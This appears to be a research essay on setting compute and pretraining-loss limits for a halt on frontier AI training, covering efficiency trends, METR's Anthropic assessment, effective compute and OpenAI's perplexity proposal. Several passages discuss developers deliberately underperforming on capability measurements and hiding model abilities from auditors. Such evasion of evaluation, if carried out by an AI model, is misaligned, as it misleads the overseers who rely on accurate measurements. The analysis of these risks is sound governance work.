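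Six months into a halt, the compute needed to reach the trigger capability would have fallen to about 1.6×10^26 FLOP if software efficiency improves 10x a year, or 6.5×10^25 if it improves 60x a year. Both are above the edge of 5×10^25, so a tenfold margin can last through a short halt even at the fastest of these rates. After a year, the compute needed would equal the edge at 10x, and at 60x it would be about 8×10^24, a sixth of the edge. A halt of that length needs an edge that is lowered over time, a wider initial margin, or restrictions on research.

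### Some improvements only help large runs

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10x a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, but a writer at Epoch AI doesn't think the two models' designs differ enough to explain that. Better data probably accounts for much of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often machine-written data, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Some of the apparent progress may also have come from making runs bigger.

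Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without individual innovations and found that some help much more in larger runs. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. The total gain, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, is more than 20,000x. Most of it comes from the transformer and "Chinchilla rebalancing", a better split of compute between model size and training data.

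Other innovations added little. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly credits the transformer with a 10x to 50x gain at large scale but finds no training gain from multi-query attention, which makes a model cheaper to run.

Over the same period, developers of notable models were increasing their training compute by about 4.1x a year. If an innovation is worth more in larger runs, its measured benefit grows as the runs do, even when nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what others recorded as progress over time was an effect of growing compute. By their figures, the gain at 10^23 FLOP is only 2.23x a year.

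This could help a halt considerably, because runs below the band can't keep growing. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.4. If a new method followed the same pattern and was worth 10x in a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, it would be worth about 4x at the band's edge of 5×10^25, and at 10^24 it would be slightly worse than the method it replaced. Small runs would then improve more slowly than the headline rate implies.

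It would be risky to build that into a rule yet. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so even the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across at least five orders of magnitude. The trigger model is another 5,000 times larger. The experiments also leave out better data and post-training, which may have produced most of the recent gains. An Epoch AI article notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and calls data the more likely explanation.

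MIRI's estimate is also hard to explain by scale. It tracks the model that reaches a fixed score with the least compute, so each new record uses less compute than the last. A method that helps only in larger runs can't produce such a record. However, larger models can help smaller ones by generating their training data, and a halt would prevent the training of better models to generate that data. Catch-up progress might therefore slow down, even if the methods themselves worked well at every size.

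### METR's assessment of Anthropic

So far, g has been constant. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reported evidence that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, had sped up. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research, using internal benchmark scores, figures on training compute and efficiency, and about 15 interviews with staff.

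*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was much less sure of that.

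The acceleration depends a good deal on how it is measured. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x across different analyses of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow start would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. But METR might have underestimated the speed-up if AI is about to take over more of the research.

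Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

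Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap". thezvi thinks Congress should subpoena the company to see the full report. McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a public document, but it also implies that a leak could help developers elsewhere catch up faster. A regulator setting a compute band would need the redacted figures, because METR had access to historical data on algorithmic efficiency, the closest thing anyone has to a direct measurement of g at a leading company.

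METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the share is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them more chips for experiments too, and those chips would explain part of the acceleration. In one of his models, taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

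The dispute matters for a halt because stopping large runs would free chips for experiments. Under that equation, doubling research compute would make software progress about 37% faster, raising a rate of 10x a year to about 23x. Researchers could also keep using their existing AI models. A halt that covers only large training runs could therefore leave both proposed causes in place and even strengthen one.

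### What acceleration does to the margin

METR's doubling describes how fast one company's best models improve, which depends on larger runs as well as better methods, so it is not an efficiency rate. But if software progress everywhere went twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, and g would be squared. A rate of 3x would become 9x, and 10x would become 100x. A tenfold margin would last half as long, about a year in the first case and six months in the second.

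The gains at Anthropic may not carry over to smaller runs elsewhere. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks algorithmic progress might be much slower if developers couldn't scale up training, because some algorithms become useful only at new scales. He counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as evidence against this. But METR was studying a company that was free to train larger models, so its finding is weaker evidence about progress under a halt.

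A schedule that assumes a constant rate of progress lowers the compute line too slowly if progress accelerates, even gradually. Suppose progress starts at 10x a year and its pace doubles steadily over the following 12 months. The compute needed for the trigger capability then falls about 32-fold in that year instead of tenfold, and a tenfold margin runs out in just under nine months. Forecasters have not predicted such changes well. Greenblatt, according to thezvi, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. A regulator would do better to measure g again during the halt, using the developers' internal records, than to fix one value in the rule until the restart.

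## Can the band be set in effective compute?

A raw-FLOP edge treats an efficient run and a wasteful one alike. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying a run's compute by the efficiency of its methods:

effective compute = raw FLOP × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor compares those methods with a stated reference method. A factor of 5 means the reference method would need five times as much compute to get the same result. In a triggered halt, the natural reference is the trigger model's own recipe. The trigger model then has a factor of 1 and its effective compute is the 5×10^26 FLOP it used, so the edge of a tenfold band is 5×10^25.

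Suppose a rival plans a run of 4×10^25 FLOP, which is just outside the band when measured in raw compute. If the rival's methods are five times as efficient as the trigger model's, the run counts as 2×10^26 FLOP and has to stop. The correction can also let a run continue, since a run of 8×10^25 FLOP with methods half as efficient as the trigger model's counts as only 4×10^25.

An edge set in effective compute also adjusts automatically as methods improve. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, a run with the newest methods reaches the edge at 5×10^24 raw FLOP, without any change to the rule. Inspectors still have to find that run. Barnett warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and changing the unit would not help in that case.

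### Measuring the factor

To compare a rival's methods with the trigger model's, an assessor first has to specify the reference recipe, meaning the model design, the data and the training settings. The assessor also needs a test set of text and code that neither company has trained on, and should measure loss on it per byte, because companies split text into tokens differently.

The next step is to train a series of small models with each recipe, say at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, and record every model's loss. If 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, as MIRI assumes, the largest of these models would take about $1,000 of compute.

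The assessor then fits a curve to each series, usually of this form:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

L is the loss and C the compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, while A and α set the height and steepness of the rest. To get the factor, the assessor reads off the loss that the rival's curve predicts for the planned run, finds how much compute the reference curve needs to reach the same loss, and divides that by the planned run's compute. If the two curves share the same E and α, the answer is the same at every scale:

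factor = (A of the reference / A of the rival)^(1/α)

With α at 0.15, for example, a rival whose A is 21% lower has a factor of about 5.

### Where extrapolation fails

The small models use at most 10^21 FLOP, and the run in question may be ten thousand times larger. Suppose the assessor measures a factor of 5 at 10^21 FLOP and assumes that both curves have an exponent of 0.15. If the rival's true exponent is 0.155, the factor at 10^25 FLOP is 6.8, so a run of that size would count as 6.8×10^25 FLOP and fall inside the band. If the true exponent is 0.145, the factor is 3.7, and the same run would count as 3.7×10^25 FLOP and fall outside it. An error of about 3% in one exponent is enough to change the result, and an estimate from a handful of small models can easily be off by that much.

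The curves also flatten as compute grows, so a small error in loss produces a large error in estimated effective compute. If only 0.13 of removable loss is left and the exponent is 0.15, misjudging the loss by 0.01 changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.7.

Some methods, such as the transformer, also give a greater advantage in larger runs. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, assuming that the transformer's advantage stayed constant would have underestimated it by a factor of four after a thirtyfold increase in compute. Data can cause the opposite error. If a company has enough excellent text to train a small model but not a large one, tests on small models will overstate how well its recipe works at larger scale.

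The trigger model reduces the problem somewhat. Its developer knows the loss it reached after 4×10^26 FLOP of pretraining, so the reference curve has a measurement at the top end and only the rival's curve has to be extrapolated.

### How Anthropic used effective compute

The best-documented use of effective compute is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level that worried it. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold interval, a model that narrowly avoided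 triggering one test would be tested again before it became dangerous. If a test did trigger and the necessary security was not ready, the company would pause training.

Anthropic dropped the 6x figure for its buffer from its policy after about a year. In October 2024, it acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, since its "current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" (Anthropic, 2026). It had used observation and rough predictions instead. Setting a compute band poses the same problem, because the band's width rests on a similar prediction about how far a model is from a dangerous capability.

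Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold interval. It required a full assessment when a model had gained 4x in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The company measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for those improvements. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question.

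That version also had a rule for pausing training that resembles a small scale-wide halt inside one company. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company would not train another with "comparable or greater capabilities" until the security was in place. It defined comparable as 1x or more in effective compute, which leaves no margin. In the running example, a run with methods five times as efficient would have to pause after 8×10^25 FLOP of pretraining, when its effective compute matched the trigger model's 4×10^26. The rival's run of 4×10^25 would finish without interruption. A company that can watch its own run every day might manage without a margin, but a regulator relying on other people's measurements would need one.

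The outside critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether a model was due for a full assessment, and wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that they did not understand the complaint. They conceded that earlier tests had significantly under-elicited the models' capabilities, but thought the models were too far from the thresholds for this to matter. A measure of effective compute that relies on capability tests would be subject to the same kind of error.

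Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has an effective-compute trigger. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Its firm commitments to delay development depend on what competitors do, for example on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. The old arithmetic still appears in a footnote about the pace of progress, where 3x more compute and 3x better efficiency make a 9x "effective scaleup".

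### The case against using it in regulation

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) compare possible metrics for regulating general-purpose AI. In their preliminary ranking, effective compute follows risk more closely than raw compute does, but it is harder to measure, easier to circumvent and harder for outsiders to verify. They call it highly promising but advise regulators not to use it yet. They think it suits companies better, and cite OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as developers that can use it to decide when to test their models.

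One obstacle to setting the band in effective compute is that nobody has agreed on how to measure it. Any definition needs a performance measure and a point in the model's life at which to apply it. Loss changes smoothly with compute, but may not reflect what a model can do in the world. Benchmark scores are more closely related to the risk, but they can jump suddenly and depend on choices such as whether the model may reason step by step before answering. Fine-tuning and other post-training methods can improve performance as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute would, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite, so an efficiency factor measured on base models may miss large gains.

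The choice of benchmark could easily decide which companies have to stop. Suppose a company has greatly improved its programming data, so its methods are eight times as efficient as the reference on coding tests but only twice as efficient on biology tests. Its run of 10^25 FLOP would count as 8×10^25 on coding and 2×10^25 on biology. A regulator could use tests related to the capability that triggered the halt, so coding would matter most after a hacking result. But companies would then know which tests to do badly on to lower their count.

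This is a serious problem because a developer near the edge of the band wants its methods to look inefficient. It could give the assessor an old recipe or train the small models carelessly. The trigger model's developer also has a reason to make its methods look worse than they are, because its rivals would then look more efficient by comparison and more of them would have to stop.

Heim and Koessler say that checking effective compute may take more proprietary information than checking raw compute, and that publishing the results could expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition. During a halt, developers below the band's lower edge could also use a public list of efficiency factors to decide whose researchers to hire. But keeping the factors secret makes cheating harder to catch.

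Effective compute also can't be measured in time for a halt. Heim and Koessler point out that, unlike raw compute, it requires analyzing how the model performs once it exists. Companies can forecast that performance, but the forecasts are still highly unreliable.

A raw-FLOP threshold can also miss distilled and fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Effective compute handles distillation fairly well if the assessor measures the finished model, because a student model that performs like a 10^26 FLOP run is counted as a 10^26 FLOP run, however little compute its own training took. Estimates from small trial models are less reliable for distillation, because how much a student learns depends on its teacher, and a developer could switch to a stronger teacher after the trials.

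### What an assessor could do about it

The objection about secrecy applies mainly to publishing. A developer could show its recipe, training logs and small models to an assessor who must keep them confidential, and the assessor could run the models on a hidden test set. Anthropic accepted something close to this when it let METR see its efficiency data. It has also committed, in certain cases, to giving outside reviewers its Risk Reports with only legally necessary redactions, and those reviewers may publish criticism but not trade secrets. An assessor who held the recipes of every leading company would be an obvious target for spies, so inspecting the recipes on each company's own servers would be safer.

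The assessor can also partly solve the timing problem by measuring a developer's training recipe before the full model exists, using small trial models that take only a few days to train. If the assessor repeated this every few months, each developer's factor would already be on file when a trigger model appeared. A change in methods would make the filed figure outdated, so the rule would have to require a new measurement after any major change.

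Coarse classes would help with imprecision. The extrapolation above gave anything from 3.7 to 6.8, and it would be foolish to let a court argue about where in that range the truth lies. The assessor could instead place each recipe in a broad class and treat it as if it were at the top of that class:

| Measured efficiency relative to the trigger model | Factor applied | Lower edge in raw FLOP |
|---|---|---|
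| Up to 1x | 1 | 5×10^25 |
| Above 1x, up to 3x | 3 | 1.7×10^25 |
| Above 3x, up to 10x | 10 | 5×10^24 |
| Above 10x, up to 30x | 30 | 1.7×10^24 |

The recipe with an uncertain factor falls in the third class at both ends of the factor's range, so its run of 10^25 FLOP has to stop. Developers can argue only about the boundaries between classes. But some runs stop unnecessarily. For example, a run of 6×10^24 FLOP with a true factor of 3.5 would still be inside the band, even though its effective compute is 2.1×10^25 FLOP, less than half the edge.

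Sorting developers into classes does little to stop them from deliberately underperforming when they are measured. A regulator could put any developer that refuses measurement in the highest class, which would give companies a reason to take part but not to do so honestly. To give them a reason to be honest, somebody has to compare the prediction with the finished model.

### Capability indices as a reference scale

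Heim and Koessler suggest that a standard measure of effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, based on an agreed basket of benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index already has such a basket. It estimates one ability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

To convert a score into effective compute, an assessor would need to know how the score rises with compute when the method stays the same. If ten times as much compute adds 10 points under the reference method, a model that scores 7 points above a reference model has about five times its effective compute, since 10^0.7 is about 5. This conversion would be rough, because companies rarely train a whole family of large models with one unchanged method. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, so a regulator may learn little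 from it about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

An index can rank finished models despite these flaws, and unlike a FLOP count, it would place an efficient model above a larger but weaker one. It can't rank a planned run, because there are no answers to score, and a half-trained model's score is a poor guide to the finished model's. To predict the final score, the assessor would need to know how good the developer's methods are, and so would still have to measure the efficiency factor.

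The index is more useful as a check on developers' honesty. If a company says a model took 3×10^25 FLOP of effective compute, but the model scores the same as models at 2×10^26, the factor the company filed was probably too low. The assessor can then raise the factor for other runs that use the same recipe. The correction comes too late to stop the first model, but a company that expects the comparison has less to gain from a careless set of trial models.

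### Which decisions could rest on it

The first order to stop should be based on raw FLOP. A regulator can apply a band edge set in raw FLOP to every developer on the day of the trigger, including those whose methods nobody has measured. Heim and Koessler think raw compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures are ultimately required, but they accept it as a basis for precautionary measures that regulators can later remove. A halt would be an unusually burdensome precaution, so their condition that regulators be able to lift it is especially important.

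Effective compute could then extend the halt to efficient runs below the raw edge, such as the rival's run at 4×10^25. The extension could happen within days if the assessor already has the rival's recipe on file. The measurement doesn't have to be very accurate, because a mistake would only leave some chips idle until a review corrected it.

Releasing a run above the raw edge on the grounds that its methods seem inefficient would be much riskier. The developer supplies most of the evidence and benefits if the factor comes out low, and a mistake could let someone finish a second dangerous model. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence for release than for inclusion, at least until assessors have a record of predicting finished models correctly.

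A developer's legal limit also shouldn't be set in effective compute, because inspectors can't read effective compute off a chip and a company could disagree with the assessor about it in good faith. The assessor can instead use the factor to set each developer a limit in raw FLOP, such as 5×10^24 for a recipe in the third class. Inspectors then only have to check the number of chips and the dates, as they would under a simple FLOP rule.

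## Would a limit on pretraining loss work better?

Effective compute is a prediction of how good a model will be, based on what goes into it. A regulator could instead limit pretraining loss directly, which is the quantity assessors compare to measure efficiency. Developers would then have to stop training a base model once it predicted unseen text or code as well as the rule allowed.

The usual measure of loss is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave the next four tokens in a file of code probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity would be 1.15. A better model might give the same tokens 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2,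 for a log-perplexity of 0.79. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. For the better model it is about 2.2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

A limit on this number adjusts for better methods without anyone having to estimate g. Suppose the trigger model's base model reached a loss of 0.76 after 4×10^26 FLOP of pretraining. A developer with methods ten times as efficient would reach that loss with 4×10^25 FLOP, and one with methods a hundred times as efficient would need 4×10^24. A limit at 0.76 would stop both at the same quality of prediction.

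Gaps of that size may already exist. Magic, a company that builds coding models, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to have matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic's run cost about $0.5 million and used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute. If DeepSeek's model had triggered a halt, a tenfold compute band would have missed Magic's run, while a limit at DeepSeek's loss would have stopped the run when it reached that loss. These figures come from Magic, although it had another company check the rival models' scores.

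### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to set common limits on AI development. He argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring them out. Benchmarks wear out as models improve, whereas OpenAI has been tracking perplexity on held-out data for years. Pachocki therefore expects it to remain informative, and he published the company's figures:

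| Base model | Log-perplexity | Capabilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | "Transformative" capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |

The whole range is narrow. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and 0.8 to about 45%. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.7. He says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

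He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him as wanting the standard to specify "a first limit on development" and what developers must achieve before passing it. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

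Pachocki himself names four difficulties, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces:

- Companies use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. As models approach that floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

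A triggered halt mostly avoids the problem of perplexity not matching a task, because the trigger model has a known loss and a failed test. The unknown floor is still a problem if the regulator wants a safety margin. Suppose the limit is the loss that the trigger model's recipe would have reached with a tenth of the pretraining compute. On the curve from the discussion of effective compute, with an exponent of 0.15, the removable part of that loss would be about 1.4 times as large as the trigger model's. The limit would be about 0.83 if the floor is 0.6, and 0.91 if the floor is 0.4. At 0.91, the halt would prohibit anything better than GPT-4's base model from 2023.

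The regulator can avoid guessing the floor by using the smaller models that developers usually train before a very large run. If one of those was trained with about 4×10^25 FLOP, its loss would be the limit. If they all used less, their losses would still narrow the range.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published its analysis of the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI had released the log-perplexity of 13 models on one held-out dataset from its own codebase. METR fitted two straight lines to these values, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

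METR calls the acceleration very striking but says more data would help interpret it. The later line covers less than a year, and OpenAI didn't publish how much compute each model took. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish better methods from bigger training runs.

If AI is now doing much of the research, the faster rate could last or increase. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The company also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

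In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers the more mundane explanation that two years of delayed research and postponed scaling arrived together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, and that once it fixed the problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use its idle capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

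Reporting from before the acceleration supports part of this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described a pause in scaling in October 2025, caused partly by a shortage of chips. An Epoch AI analyst estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. A company in that position would probably wait until it had more chips, and its loss would then fall quickly.

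We can tell these explanations apart by seeing whether the fast rate continues. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR, in its separate study of Anthropic, concluded that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up there but couldn't explain why it had lasted. OpenAI's curve hasn't been steep for long enough to apply the same test. If gw is right, though, OpenAI's case gives a rough idea of how a halt might end. Although nobody had prohibited OpenAI from training larger models, two years of delay were enough to produce a sudden drop once the research and chips were both ready.

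### Doubts about the measurement

The fall in loss may also look sharper than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k.

How a tokenizer splits text matters because log-perplexity is an average per token. A model with a total loss of 910 on a 4,000-byte file has a log-perplexity of 0.91 if its tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens. If the tokenizer divides it into 900, the log-perplexity is 1.01, although the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected switch to fewer, longer tokens would therefore have hidden some of OpenAI's earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper. But a switch made with GPT-4o in 2024 can't by itself explain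 a sudden change in 2026.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's whole shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

A regulator can remove the tokenizer problem by measuring loss per byte, as Magic did. Both versions of the file above come to 0.33 bits per byte. Differences in training data are harder to handle. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of data and methods from 2019 to 2025. They judged the models by benchmarks because they considered it unfair to compare models trained on different data by their loss on a fixed dataset. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If most progress comes from data, a loss limit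 has a serious weakness if it can't fairly compare models trained on different data.

Magic's results show how much the test set can matter. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48x on private code, 21x on mathematics papers and 127x on worked mathematics solutions. A loss limit based on the papers would let Magic train for much longer, relative to DeepSeek, than one based on the worked solutions.

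OpenAI measures loss on its own code because outsiders have never seen it. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff who call this code their best held-out test and joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). The test makes sense within OpenAI, but it may favor OpenAI's models over other companies' because the code is written in OpenAI's style.

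Microsoft has already tried comparing its MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's models. It scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. But PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief said companies' scores are not directly comparable. For a halt, the comparison only has to be good enough to show which companies' models are close to the trigger model. A regulator could make that comparison reasonably well with its own secret test set, weighted towards material related to the dangerous capability.

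### How much capability loss can miss

Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet anyone who has used both will find GPT-5.2 more intelligent, which suggests that loss does not track intelligence.

METR's measurements of programming tasks suggest that much changed in between. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a human programmer about 4 minutes, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about 3 hours. GPT-5.2 managed about 6 hours, or 90 times as long as GPT-4. These estimates are very noisy, but no plausible error would explain a difference that large.

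Progress on other measures even sped up while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it.

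A loss limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have left developers free to make many of these gains. In the running example, too, a fifth of the trigger model's compute went to post-training, which might be the main source of the dangerous capability. If so, a rival could start with a somewhat worse base model, stay within the loss limit and reach the same capability with better post-training. The halt would need a separate rule for post-training.

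### Gaming and unused progress

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2 December 2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, assess a simple version of Pachocki's proposal in which companies would train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They conclude that it would help, but less than other ways to slow AI down.

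Larsen and colleagues worry that companies could game the metric. A developer near the limit wants its loss to look high, and it may be able to train a capable model that scores badly on the test. They think auditors would probably notice crude attempts, but the auditors would need the technical skill to read the training algorithms and inspect the data. Auditors might also have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had deliberately hidden.

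An honest developer could cause similar trouble by changing its tokenizer, or training the model to predict several tokens at once, for ordinary technical reasons. It could be unclear whether this counted as gaming. The standard would therefore need regular amendments and an adjudicator, which Pachocki's post doesn't name.

The other main worry about a loss limit is overhang, the progress that builds up unused during a halt. Companies would keep looking for better pretraining methods but couldn't use them to train better base models. Those methods could leak to developers outside the agreement, or produce very fast growth once someone lifted or broke the limit. If methods became ten times as efficient during a halt, the next run of 5×10^26 FLOP would match a run of 5×10^27 FLOP using the trigger model's methods. A compute line leaves less progress unused, because developers can use new methods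 in runs below it that a loss limit would block.

Larsen and colleagues don't think the overhang is a reason to reject the proposal. Nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and the delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would support the limit much more strongly if it came with restrictions on research into pretraining algorithms.

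They are less worried about comparing companies, since they think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. They worry more about post-training. They find it plausible that current base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then most likely build even smarter systems despite the cap. They see this as making the limit incomplete but still useful.

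### Using compute and loss together

Nobody can measure a model's loss before training begins, so a loss limit can't by itself decide which runs may start. Developers can forecast the final loss from small trial models, but a regulator relying on those forecasts would face the same problems as with efficiency factors. The regulator could instead let every run start and stop each one when it reached the limit, but by then the developer would have spent a lot of money and would press for permission to finish.

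Once a run is under way, though, checking its loss takes little compute. Testing a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 2×10^19 FLOP, or roughly half a second on the trigger model's 100,000 chips. An assessor could test a saved copy of the model each time the run's total compute grew by a fifth. Near a limit of 0.83, loss would normally fall by less than 0.01 between checks.

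Loss can fall faster near the end of a run, because developers often make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights as they finish. A model whose loss is just above the limit might therefore fall below it within days. The assessor should stop the run sooner, to allow for the drop seen at that stage in the developer's earlier runs.

A combined rule would use raw compute to decide which runs may start or continue, and loss to stop efficient runs that the compute limit misses. The table applies the edge of 5×10^25 FLOP and a loss limit of 0.83 to four runs, assuming a floor of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.15. For simplicity, it also assumes that all of their compute goes to pretraining.

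| Planned run (FLOP) | Efficiency relative to the trigger model | Compute line | Loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^26 | 1x | Must stop | Not needed |
| 4×10^25 | 5x | May continue | Stops it at about 8×10^24 FLOP |
| 2×10^25 | 1x | May continue | Finishes at about 0.85 |
| 6×10^25 | 0.5x | Must stop | Would have finished at about 0.84 |
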